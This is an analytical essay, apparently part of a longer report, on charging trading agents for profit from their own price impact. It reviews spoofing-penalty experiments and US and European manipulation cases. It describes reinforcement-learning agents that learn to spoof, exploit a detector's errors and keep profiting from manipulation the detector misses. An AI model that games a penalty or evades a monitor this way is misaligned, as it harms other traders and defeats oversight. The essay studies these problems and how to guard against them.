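Nobody seems to have trained an agent on a reward that subtracts the profit from its own price impact, so the evidence has to come from related experiments. These usually penalize manipulative acts, such as spoof orders, instead of the profit from them. A large enough penalty works there because the builder knows exactly which acts to penalize. A penalty on an estimated share of the profit has to work without that knowledge.

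### Fines on labelled acts

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, modelled a trader in a rising market as a piece moving around a small grid. Each square stands for a level of growth in her portfolio, and each move costs 1. One blocked square represents a contract that is hard to buy because few people are selling. She can go around it honestly or spoof to move it. Without fines, spoofing is among the best actions in most squares. From one square, she reaches her target in two moves if she spoofs and in four if she doesn't. When the researchers raised the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal.

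The paper doesn't explain the number, but it looks like the break-even point. Each later step is discounted by 5%, and the results fit a target that gives a reward of 1 at every step once reached, which makes it worth 20. From that square, the honest route is then worth 12.58 and the spoofing route 17.10 minus the fine, so spoofing stops being worthwhile when the fine exceeds 4.52. The fine only has to make spoofing worse than the best honest alternative, so it can be smaller if honest trading pays well.

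They also tried making the spoofing unreliable, so that it shifted the obstacle only half or a tenth of the time. Spoofing remained optimal in several squares, and they concluded that fines work better. But they had labelled every action as honest or manipulative in advance, so their fine could never miss a manipulative action or hit an honest one. Real orders don't have such labels, and honest traders cancel orders too.

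Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, used a more realistic market, with parameters estimated from Nasdaq data on Intel shares. An investor has five minutes to sell 30 shares. She can sell immediately at the bid, wait with resting orders at the ask, or add large spoof orders to buy, which make the book buy-heavy. Other traders send immediate buy orders about five times as often when the book is buy-heavy as when it is neutral. The investor maximises

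$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{final wealth} - \phi_q\int Q_t^2\,dt - \phi_f\times\text{seconds spent spoofing}\right]$$

where $Q_t$ is the number of shares she still holds, $\phi_q$ sets the penalty for holding them, and $\phi_f$ is the expected fine per second. Cartea and colleagues worked out the best strategy and simulated it 10,000 times. The table gives averages, with the gain measured before subtracting the fine.

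| Fine per second | Sold with resting orders | Sold immediately | Bought by accident through spoof orders | Gain over not spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | $12.13 |
| $0.027 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | $7.07 |
| $0.04 | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | $0 |

The investor stopped spoofing when fined $0.04 a second, which adds up to $12 over five minutes, about as much as spoofing earned. A fine two thirds as large reduced the gain from spoofing by only about 40%. The model assumes that other traders go on trusting the order book, so it probably overstates the gain. In a similar simulation with no fine, spoofing raised the final price by 52 cents on average.

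The fine also has to grow with the size of the trade. If the investor sells 30 lots of 300 shares instead of 30 single shares, she gains about $3,640 from spoofing, and the fine has to be $12 a second to have the same effect. A charge on profit would grow with the trade automatically.

The gain from spoofing also depends on the market's liquidity. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a spoofer in nine simulated markets with different amounts of liquidity. Spoofing was much less profitable in the most liquid markets. A fixed fine just high enough to deter spoofing in a liquid simulator could therefore be too low in a thin market.

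The reward in that experiment valued the spoofer's inventory at the asset's final fundamental value, so pushing up the market price didn't raise the value assigned to that inventory. The spoofer could still profit by selling at inflated prices, so valuing inventory correctly doesn't remove the incentive to spoof. However, Gu and colleagues built the spoof order into the strategy, and the agent learned only what price to ask for its genuine sale.

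### Charging for an estimated share of the profit

The impact-gain charge subtracts own-impact profit whenever that profit is positive. The agent that misled its followers made an own-impact profit of 50. If the builder's method detects only 60% of this, the charge is 30 and the agent keeps 20, so training would still favour manipulation over doing nothing.

The builder could multiply the charge. If the method detects a fraction $d$ of the profit and the builder multiplies the detected amount by $m$, the agent's reward is $50(1-md)$. With $d=0.6$, $m$ must exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, to make manipulation worse than doing nothing. Economists who study law enforcement have a similar rule, which divides the penalty by the probability of being caught.

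Multiplying the charge also multiplies the builder's errors about honest traders. The agent that made the same trades because it foresaw good news had a true own-impact profit of −50. Suppose that in both cases the builder estimates that the price without the agent would have been 102 when the agent sold. The estimated own-impact profit is then 30 for both agents, which is 60% of the manipulator's true figure and 80 too high for the honest agent. Multiplying by 1.67 takes away the whole profit of 50 from each of them. Changing the multiplier can't make the charge fair, because the estimate is the same for both agents.

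Even errors that average out to zero lead to a charge, because the builder charges for positive estimates and pays nothing back for negative ones. Suppose a market maker earns 2 from the spread and has no own-impact profit, but the estimate of that profit is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. Half the time it pays nothing, and half the time it pays 16.7, so its average reward is about −6.3 and it would learn to stop providing liquidity. Averaging the estimates over many sessions before applying the charge would reduce this problem, but has the same drawback as a long accounting period.

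The charge could instead be based on harm to others. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1994) showed for legal liability in general that even a small underestimate of the gain can make a harmful act worthwhile, whereas a similar underestimate of the harm doesn't matter if the harm is much larger than the gain. In Dai and colleagues' model of prediction contracts, ordinary buyers lose 2.8 cents per contract, while the manipulator's average profit is 0.2 cents. A charge for 60% of the harm would be about 1.7 cents, more than eight times that profit.

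This advantage disappears when the harm and the gain are equal. The agent that misled its followers made 50, and other traders lost 50, so detecting 60% of their losses would again leave it with 20. Harm can also be harder to attribute, and a rerun without the agent would miss most of the 2.8 cents.

### Why an optimiser finds the errors

The 1.67 multiplier is based on the builder detecting 60% of the profit whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent can manipulate in two ways. One earns 50, of which the builder detects 60%, and the other earns 30, of which the builder detects 20%. With a simple charge, the rewards are 20 and 24. With a multiplier of 1.67, they are 0 and 20. The agent learns the second way. Removing that incentive would take a multiplier of 5, which would also make every mistaken charge to an honest trader five times as large.

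An agent can learn to exploit a detection method's errors without knowing that the method exists. Training compares strategies by their scores, and each score is what the builder wants to measure plus an error. A strategy can score highly because it is good or because the error favours it, so the winning strategies tend to have favourable errors. The more strategies training tries, the larger the errors it is likely to find. A method that is accurate for ordinary traders can therefore be quite inaccurate for the trained agent.

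People do the same thing deliberately. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) lists documented cases, including school exit exams in New York and pollution monitoring in China. Tsaknaki and colleagues relate the manipulation that agents learn from plain profit to reward misspecification, where the objective doesn't fully capture what the builder wants. Subtracting an estimate of the profit from the agent's own impact improves the objective, but the reward still includes any such profit that the estimate misses.

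Byrd ran the closest experiment to training against such an estimate. He wrote a spoofing program by hand and ran it in the ABIDES simulator with about a thousand other traders, ten of whom predicted prices from the order book. He then trained a neural network to recognise the program's behaviour in sequences of 20 actions. The network's only inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. It misclassified 37 of about 520,000 held-out sequences.

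Byrd then replaced the program with a learning agent that could buy, sell, post orders slightly below the market price, and cancel them. When rewarded only for profit, it learned to spoof. In a second version, he multiplied the reward for each profitable position by one minus the network's score, which runs from 0 to 1. A profit of 50 with a score of 0.6 would give a reward of 20, as in the example above. In a third, he left the reward alone and used the score to make suspicious actions less likely. The last column of the table is the average for nine of the ten traders who read the order book, excluding the one with the fastest connection.

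| Agent | Network's average score | Agent's daily profit | Order-book traders' daily loss, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't post resting buy orders or cancel | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Rewarded for profit alone | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Reward reduced by the score | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Suspicious actions made less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The guidance clearly helped, since the score and the other traders' losses both fell by about 90%. But compared with the agent that couldn't spoof, the guided agents still made about fifty times the profit, and the traders who read the order book lost nearly fifty times as much to them. The guided agents may have found a legitimate strategy that uses resting orders, though Byrd's hand-written honest strategy made only $517 a day in the same market.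 They may also have kept spoofing occasionally, or misled other traders in ways that the network didn't recognise.

The results can't show whether such an agent would stop manipulating, because Byrd used the same network to guide the agents and to evaluate them. He acknowledges that he equates spoofing with a high score from the network, and that the guidance can inhibit only behaviour the network detects.

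His reward formula may also be too lenient. It can reduce a profit to zero but can't turn it into a loss, so spoofing still pays something unless the network is completely certain. If the agent that made $61,764 a day by spoofing had its reward cut by its average score of 0.755, about $15,000 would remain, far more than the $405 from trading without spoofing. This estimate is rough because the score is an average over agents with different order sizes. Subtracting a multiple of the estimated gain would at least allow the reward to become negative.

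There is some evidence that evading detection makes manipulation less effective. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes work in which Wang and Wellman adapted a known form of spoofing to evade progressively better detectors, and the adapted spoofing misled the market less. The review adds that more sophisticated strategies could still emerge. If evading a detector always lowered the manipulator's profit, even an imperfect penalty would reduce manipulation, though it might never eliminate it.

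Work since Byrd's experiment has looked at the wider problem. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) uses spoofing by learning agents as a case study for a modular system of regulation, and discusses which components could help. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) is about trading agents that use language models. A network that looks only at orders and cancellations would miss a misleading social media post, and the profit split would miss it too, as it would any false announcement.

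### A measurement the agent doesn't train on

A builder can check a trained agent with a second measurement that played no part in its reward. In Byrd's experiment, one such measurement is the losses of the traders who read the order book, which cast doubt on the agent where the network's score alone would not. These losses don't prove manipulation, since those traders also lose money to honest competitors, but a builder could use them to decide which agents to examine more closely.

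In a simulator, the builder could train the agent with a fast, approximate estimate of its own-impact profit, then check the trained agent by rerunning sessions without its orders. If the estimate is 30 and the reruns give 50, the detection rate is 60% for the strategy the agent actually adopted, which is more useful to know than a rate measured on hand-written manipulators. The builder could then raise the multiplier, but would have to measure the detection rate again because the retrained agent might adopt a strategy with a different rate.

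The check becomes less reliable if the builder keeps training new agents until one passes. Suppose it passes a manipulative agent by mistake 10% of the time. If every agent is manipulative and the mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass. The builder has then optimised against the second measurement too, though more slowly than by training on it directly. It is safer to use a failed check to find out what is wrong with the reward than to choose among agents, and a builder who does choose among agents needs another measurement for the final test.

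The second measurement's errors also have to differ from the first's. In live trading, where nobody can rerun the market, both measurements are likely to be models of how other traders behave. If both assume that the misled followers would have bought anyway, their agreement will not be evidence that either is right.

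## Would a clean profit split satisfy the law?

If a firm could measure exactly how much of its agent's profit came from the agent's own price impact, the figure would help a court but couldn't decide a case, because neither American nor European law defines manipulation by the source of the profit. A trader can break the law while losing money, and can legally make a profit that comes entirely from moving a price.

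### What American prosecutors have to prove

In futures markets, the traditional offence of manipulation requires that the accused had the ability to influence prices, that an artificial price existed, that the accused caused it, and that the accused specifically intended to cause it. Courts call a price artificial if it doesn't reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand. A profit split would help establish ability and causation, because it relies on an estimate of what the price would have been without the agent. It doesn't show whether the forces that moved the price were legitimate, or what anyone intended.

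The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a fraud-based offence, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) implemented as Rule 180.1. The rule is based largely on Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule for shares. The CFTC doesn't have to prove an artificial price under Rule 180.1, but it must prove that the accused committed a manipulative or deceptive act intentionally or recklessly.

The Securities Exchange Act also bans a series of trades that moves a share's price if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. A separate provision for futures bans spoofing, defined as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. All of these offences depend on the trader's state of mind, and none requires a profit.

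### A lawful gain from moving a settlement price

*CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) shows how much the split can differ from the law. Donald Wilson's trading firm, DRW, held futures contracts on interest rate swaps. DRW received cash on these contracts when interest rates rose, so it could reinvest the cash at higher rates, and paid cash when rates fell, so it could borrow at lower rates. DRW worked out that this made the contracts worth more than ordinary swaps. The exchange usually settled them at about the same rates as ordinary swaps, but if someone posted bids in the last fifteen minutes of the day, it used those bids to set the settlement price. DRW posted more than a thousand such bids in 2011. Nobody accepted one, the settlement price rose, and the CFTC alleged that DRW gained at least $20 million.

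DRW's gain from the higher settlement price was own-impact profit on an external interest. Suppose DRW held 100 contracts and its bids raised the settlement price from 100 to 105. It would gain 500, and an impact-gain charge would remove all of it.

Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW. The CFTC had argued that trading intended to influence a price is illegitimate and makes the price artificial by definition. According to the law firm Skadden (2018), he rejected that theory and found that the bids had a legitimate economic rationale. DRW thought the contracts were worth more than it was bidding and would have been glad to buy at those prices. If the contracts in the example were really worth 110, the bids halved the price error, and a distortion charge would also let DRW keep its 500. The ruling is therefore closer to a test of price accuracy than to a test of where the money came from. But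 the judge didn't need to determine the contracts' value, because the CFTC had to prove that the price was artificial.

Goelman (2019), in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC*, described Wilson's efforts to move the price as "admitted (and successful)". A log showing that the firm profited from its own price impact would therefore have proved something Wilson didn't dispute.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling settled. Clifford Chance's *US Court Affirms Economic Realism and Rejects CFTC Bid* (2018) argued that the ruling's reasoning probably extends to Rule 180.1, although the judge was interpreting the older rule. Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) considered this unclear. Skadden pointed out that the decision conflicts with several CFTC settlements with financial institutions, in which the agency treated trading intended to affect a settlement price as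 attempted manipulation even if the trader was also hedging. The refinery that bought 100 barrels at the close to replace its expiring contracts would be safe under *Wilson*, but might not be under the settlements if someone there had also hoped for a high closing price. Settlements are weaker evidence of the law than a judge's ruling after a trial, because they show only what a bank agreed to pay to end a case.

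### Trades that benefit another position

In *United States v. Mulheren* (1991), the profit went to people other than the trader. Ivan Boesky told John Mulheren that he would like to see Gulf & Western stock at $45. Mulheren later bought 75,000 shares one morning in 1985, and the price rose from $44.75 to $45. Boesky and Carl Icahn then sold about 6.7 million shares back to the company at $45, so the extra 25 cents was worth almost $1.7 million to them.

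Splitting Mulheren's own profit would have shown only a loss. A split that included Boesky's and Icahn's shares would have shown a large gain from his price impact, but the arithmetic was not in dispute on appeal. The appeal court assumed, with misgivings and without deciding, that buying shares solely to raise their price is a crime. It overturned the conviction because the evidence fitted an ordinary investment equally well.

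Prosecutors might have an easier time with a learning agent, because its reward is written down. If a firm had trained an agent to increase the value of Boesky's shares as well as the firm's own account, prosecutors would not need to interpret a telephone remark to establish intent. But if the reward were plain profit, it would show only that the firm wanted to make money.

In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), another appeal court required more than a purpose. A lender held notes that it could exchange for shares at a discount to the market price, and it sold the shares short before exchanging the notes. A lower price would get it more shares, as with the floating-price bonds that Hillion and Vermaelen studied. The court held that short selling, even in large volumes, isn't manipulative unless the trader also deceives the market. The hypothetical bondholder who sold 50,000 shares and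 made $125,000 would therefore have a good defence in that court, even though all of the profit came from its own price impact.

### Orders that a trader doesn't want filled

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did better in *SEC v. Lek Securities*. It accused Avalon, a customer of the broker Lek, of two schemes. One was layering, a form of spoofing in which a trader posts several orders on one side of the book, trades on the other side at the improved price, and cancels the rest. In the other, Avalon bought or sold shares at a loss to move the prices of options on them. The SEC put the gains at more than $21 million from layering and more than $7 million from the options. Judge Denise Cote refused to dismiss the case in 2017, ruling that open-market trading can be illegal if the trader intends to manipulate the market. Lek settled, and in 2019 a jury found Avalon and two men who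 ran it liable.

A profit split that covered all of Avalon's positions would have exposed the options scheme by showing a loss from price impact on the shares and a larger gain on the options. It would have been less reliable for layering, because it does not count the gain from a false order that only helps another order to trade.

Like Avalon's false orders, DRW's bids were real offers that somebody could have accepted. Both moved prices and mostly went unfilled. The difference is whether the trader would have wanted to post the order if it couldn't influence anyone. DRW would have, since a contract worth 110 is a bargain at 105, but Avalon's false orders were useful only for the reactions they caused.

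A builder could run this test on a learning agent in a simulator by hiding an order from the other traders and from any settlement formula, then calculating whether the order is still worth posting. This applies the blind run to one order instead of a whole session. The result would be closer to what the judges in these two cases cared about than total own-impact profit is. It would still be only indirect evidence of intent, since an agent might post a worthless order because it hasn't finished learning.

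Courts have found intent in the design of conventional algorithms. In 2015, a jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing. He had paid a programmer to write software that posted large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. On one exchange, traders accepted about 36% of his small orders and fewer than 0.1% of his large ones. The programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for. If a learning agent had produced the same trading record by trial and error, no programmer could have given that testimony.

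### The Mango Markets case

Avraham Eisenberg's case might seem the easiest for a profit split. In October 2022 he used two accounts on Mango Markets, an automated cryptocurrency exchange, to sell himself hundreds of millions of contracts on the exchange's own token, MNGO. He then bought the token elsewhere, and its price rose by about 1,300% in less than an hour. The account that had bought the contracts now had an enormous paper gain. Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million of other people's cryptocurrency against that gain and withdrew it.

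But he was on both sides of the contracts. One account lost whatever the other gained from the price rise, so a split of his total profit on the contracts would show zero own-impact profit. He made money because one account could borrow against its gain while the other couldn't pay its loss. The split would have to treat an unrepaid loan as income to count this profit, and a formula that combined positions across a firm's accounts would miss it.

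A New York jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 in what the Justice Department's *Man Convicted 110 Million Cryptocurrency Scheme* called the department's first case of open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the verdict. He vacated the commodities fraud and manipulation convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and they hadn't shown enough of a connection to New York. The judge's reasons for throwing out the verdict had little to do with where the money came from.

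The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors hadn't proved that he made a false statement. Mango Markets ran on software that lent to anyone with enough collateral, and no evidence showed that borrowers promised to repay or not to manipulate prices. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) cites this as one of three recent decisions showing how hard it is to treat manipulation as an implied lie. Prosecutors appealed in 2026. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argue that the ruling would unsettle the traditional understanding of fraud.

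The wire fraud ruling matters for agents that trade on automated exchanges. If an agent makes no promises and trades against a program that applies its published formula, prosecutors have to find a deceived person elsewhere. A clean split could show who lost money and how much, but not that anyone had told them something false.

### Conduct and effects in European law

Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, relies much less on the trader's state of mind. It covers any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures, or is likely to secure, an abnormal or artificial price. The article explicitly mentions algorithmic trading. Its examples include orders that create a misleading signal by starting or exacerbating a trend, and trading at the close that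 misleads people who rely on closing prices.

These provisions do not require the trader to have intended the effect. Under other parts of the article, someone who spreads a false rumour or submits false data for a benchmark breaks the rule only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. A companion directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. A regulator can therefore fine a firm for manipulation its agent committed by accident, but a prosecutor would generally have to prove intent.

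The agent that bought ten units and misled its followers would probably fall under Article 12, even if nobody foresaw that it would learn to do this. The other agent's followers correctly inferred that the asset was worth 110, so there is a good argument that its signal was true. Because the profit split is the same for both agents, a regulator would need some other reason to think either signal was false.

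A trader can escape the ban on misleading signals and artificial prices by showing that the trade had a legitimate reason and also followed an accepted market practice, meaning one that a national regulator has formally approved. Regulators have approved few such practices, mostly for contracts under which a broker supports trading in a company's own shares. So an economic rationale like DRW's wouldn't be enough once the regulator had shown that a price was artificial. DRW would have to argue that the higher price was normal.

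In *IMC Securities* (2011), decided under an earlier directive, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a price can be at an artificial level without staying there for any minimum time. Fox and colleagues are inclined to excuse brief distortions because they think these do little harm, but a European firm couldn't count on that argument if its agent pushed a price for ten seconds before a contract settled.

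### Should a learning agent's intent matter?

An American court could look for intent in the builder of a learning agent, in the firm that kept it running, or in the agent itself. *The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention by whether an effect helps an agent to maximise its objective, and by that definition the agent that learned to mislead its followers did so intentionally. But courts punish people and companies, and it isn't clear that a program's intention in this technical sense is the firm's intention in law.

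Fletcher's test lets a court examine harm to a market's efficiency and integrity without knowing what anyone was thinking. The argument for such a test gets stronger as trading programs learn more for themselves. If liability requires a human who planned the manipulation, a firm can reduce its legal risk by giving its agent a vague objective and not looking closely at what it learns, an incentive that Fletcher's test removes.

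But harm alone could be a poor guide to blame, because a rule that punished distorting prices would also punish honest mistakes. An agent that buys because it honestly but wrongly expects good news pushes the price away from the fundamental value, and may mislead others into following. For a while it has the same effect as a manipulator, though it would normally lose money when the truth came out.

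Defenders of the intent requirement fear that a looser rule would deter useful trading. Mondaq's *District Court Judge Rejects CFTC Manipulative Intent Standard* comments on an earlier ruling in the *Wilson* case that the CFTC had to prove intent to cause an artificial price, not just intent to affect the price. The article argues that sophisticated traders always know their trades move prices, and that a market maker who posts a better bid does so to affect the price. A rule that punished traders for knowing or wanting this would cover almost everyone who trades professionally.

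This argument is at least as good a reason to keep the artificial-price element as it is to keep the intent requirement. A law could drop intent and still protect the market maker by requiring proof of a distorted price, as the European rule roughly does for fines. The argument is much stronger against a rule based on own-impact profit alone, because that rule would catch DRW and the honest agent whose followers were right.

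Measurement errors add to the worry. Suppose regulators examine 1,000 agents, of which 10 manipulate, with a method that flags 90% of the manipulators and 5% of the others. It flags 9 manipulators and about 50 agents that don't manipulate, so roughly 85% of the flags are wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing which firms to investigate, but it is far too high for deciding whom to fine. An intent requirement would help protect firms from being fined wrongly, as would a second, more accurate measurement.

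### The firm's own records

A firm that calculates its agent's own-impact profit creates evidence that either side in a case could use. If the records show that the agent lost money on its own price impact in every position it held, the firm can argue that its profit came from forecasting or from supplying liquidity. This would help a firm whose agent bought heavily just before an announcement.

The records would be an incomplete defence. They would miss some spoofing, any positions the firm left out, and positions that belonged to someone else, as in Mulheren's case. They also wouldn't show harm to other people's liquidity, and a total for the whole year could hide a few profitable manipulations.

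An opposing expert could also dispute the estimate of what the price would have been without the agent, for example by rejecting the firm's assumption that the agent's followers would have bought anyway. The firm could defend its estimate more easily if it had chosen its method before the dispute and tested it in a simulator where the right answer was known.

The same records can prove what a firm knew. Suppose an agent learns in March to push a settlement price, the firm's monthly report shows a large gain from this in April, and the agent is still trading in June. Perhaps nobody intended the March trades, but by June the firm has a document showing what its agent was doing. That would help the CFTC argue that the firm was at least reckless under Rule 180.1, without anyone having to understand the agent's neural network.

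The reward can also be evidence of what a firm knew. A firm that subtracts an estimated share of own-impact profit shows that it knew about the risk of manipulation and tried to reduce it. If its own tests found that the estimate caught only 60% of the gain, and it used a simple charge anyway, it also knew that training still rewarded manipulation.

A firm that avoids this problem by measuring nothing can still break the European rules on misleading signals, because ignorance isn't a defence. European firms that trade by algorithm must also test each algorithm before using it, to check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, and monitor their trading for signs of manipulation. In the United States, CFTC staff reminded regulated firms in December 2024 that the existing rules apply whether or not a firm uses artificial intelligence. A firm that chose not to measure might still have to explain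 why, and it would have lost the chance to stop the agent in April.

The split would be most directly useful after a court or regulator had found manipulation, because the penalty can depend on the profit. For manipulation in American futures markets, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of a fixed sum and three times the trader's gain. The Market Abuse Regulation requires that national regulators be able to fine a firm at least three times the profit it made from the infringement, if they can determine that profit. The trader who gained fifteen cents a share made ten from predicting a wave of buying and five from adding to it. Three times the profit is 45 cents a share if the whole gain counts, and 15 cents if only the part from moving the price counts. To get the lower figure, the firm would have to argue that its own estimate of the price without the agent was right.
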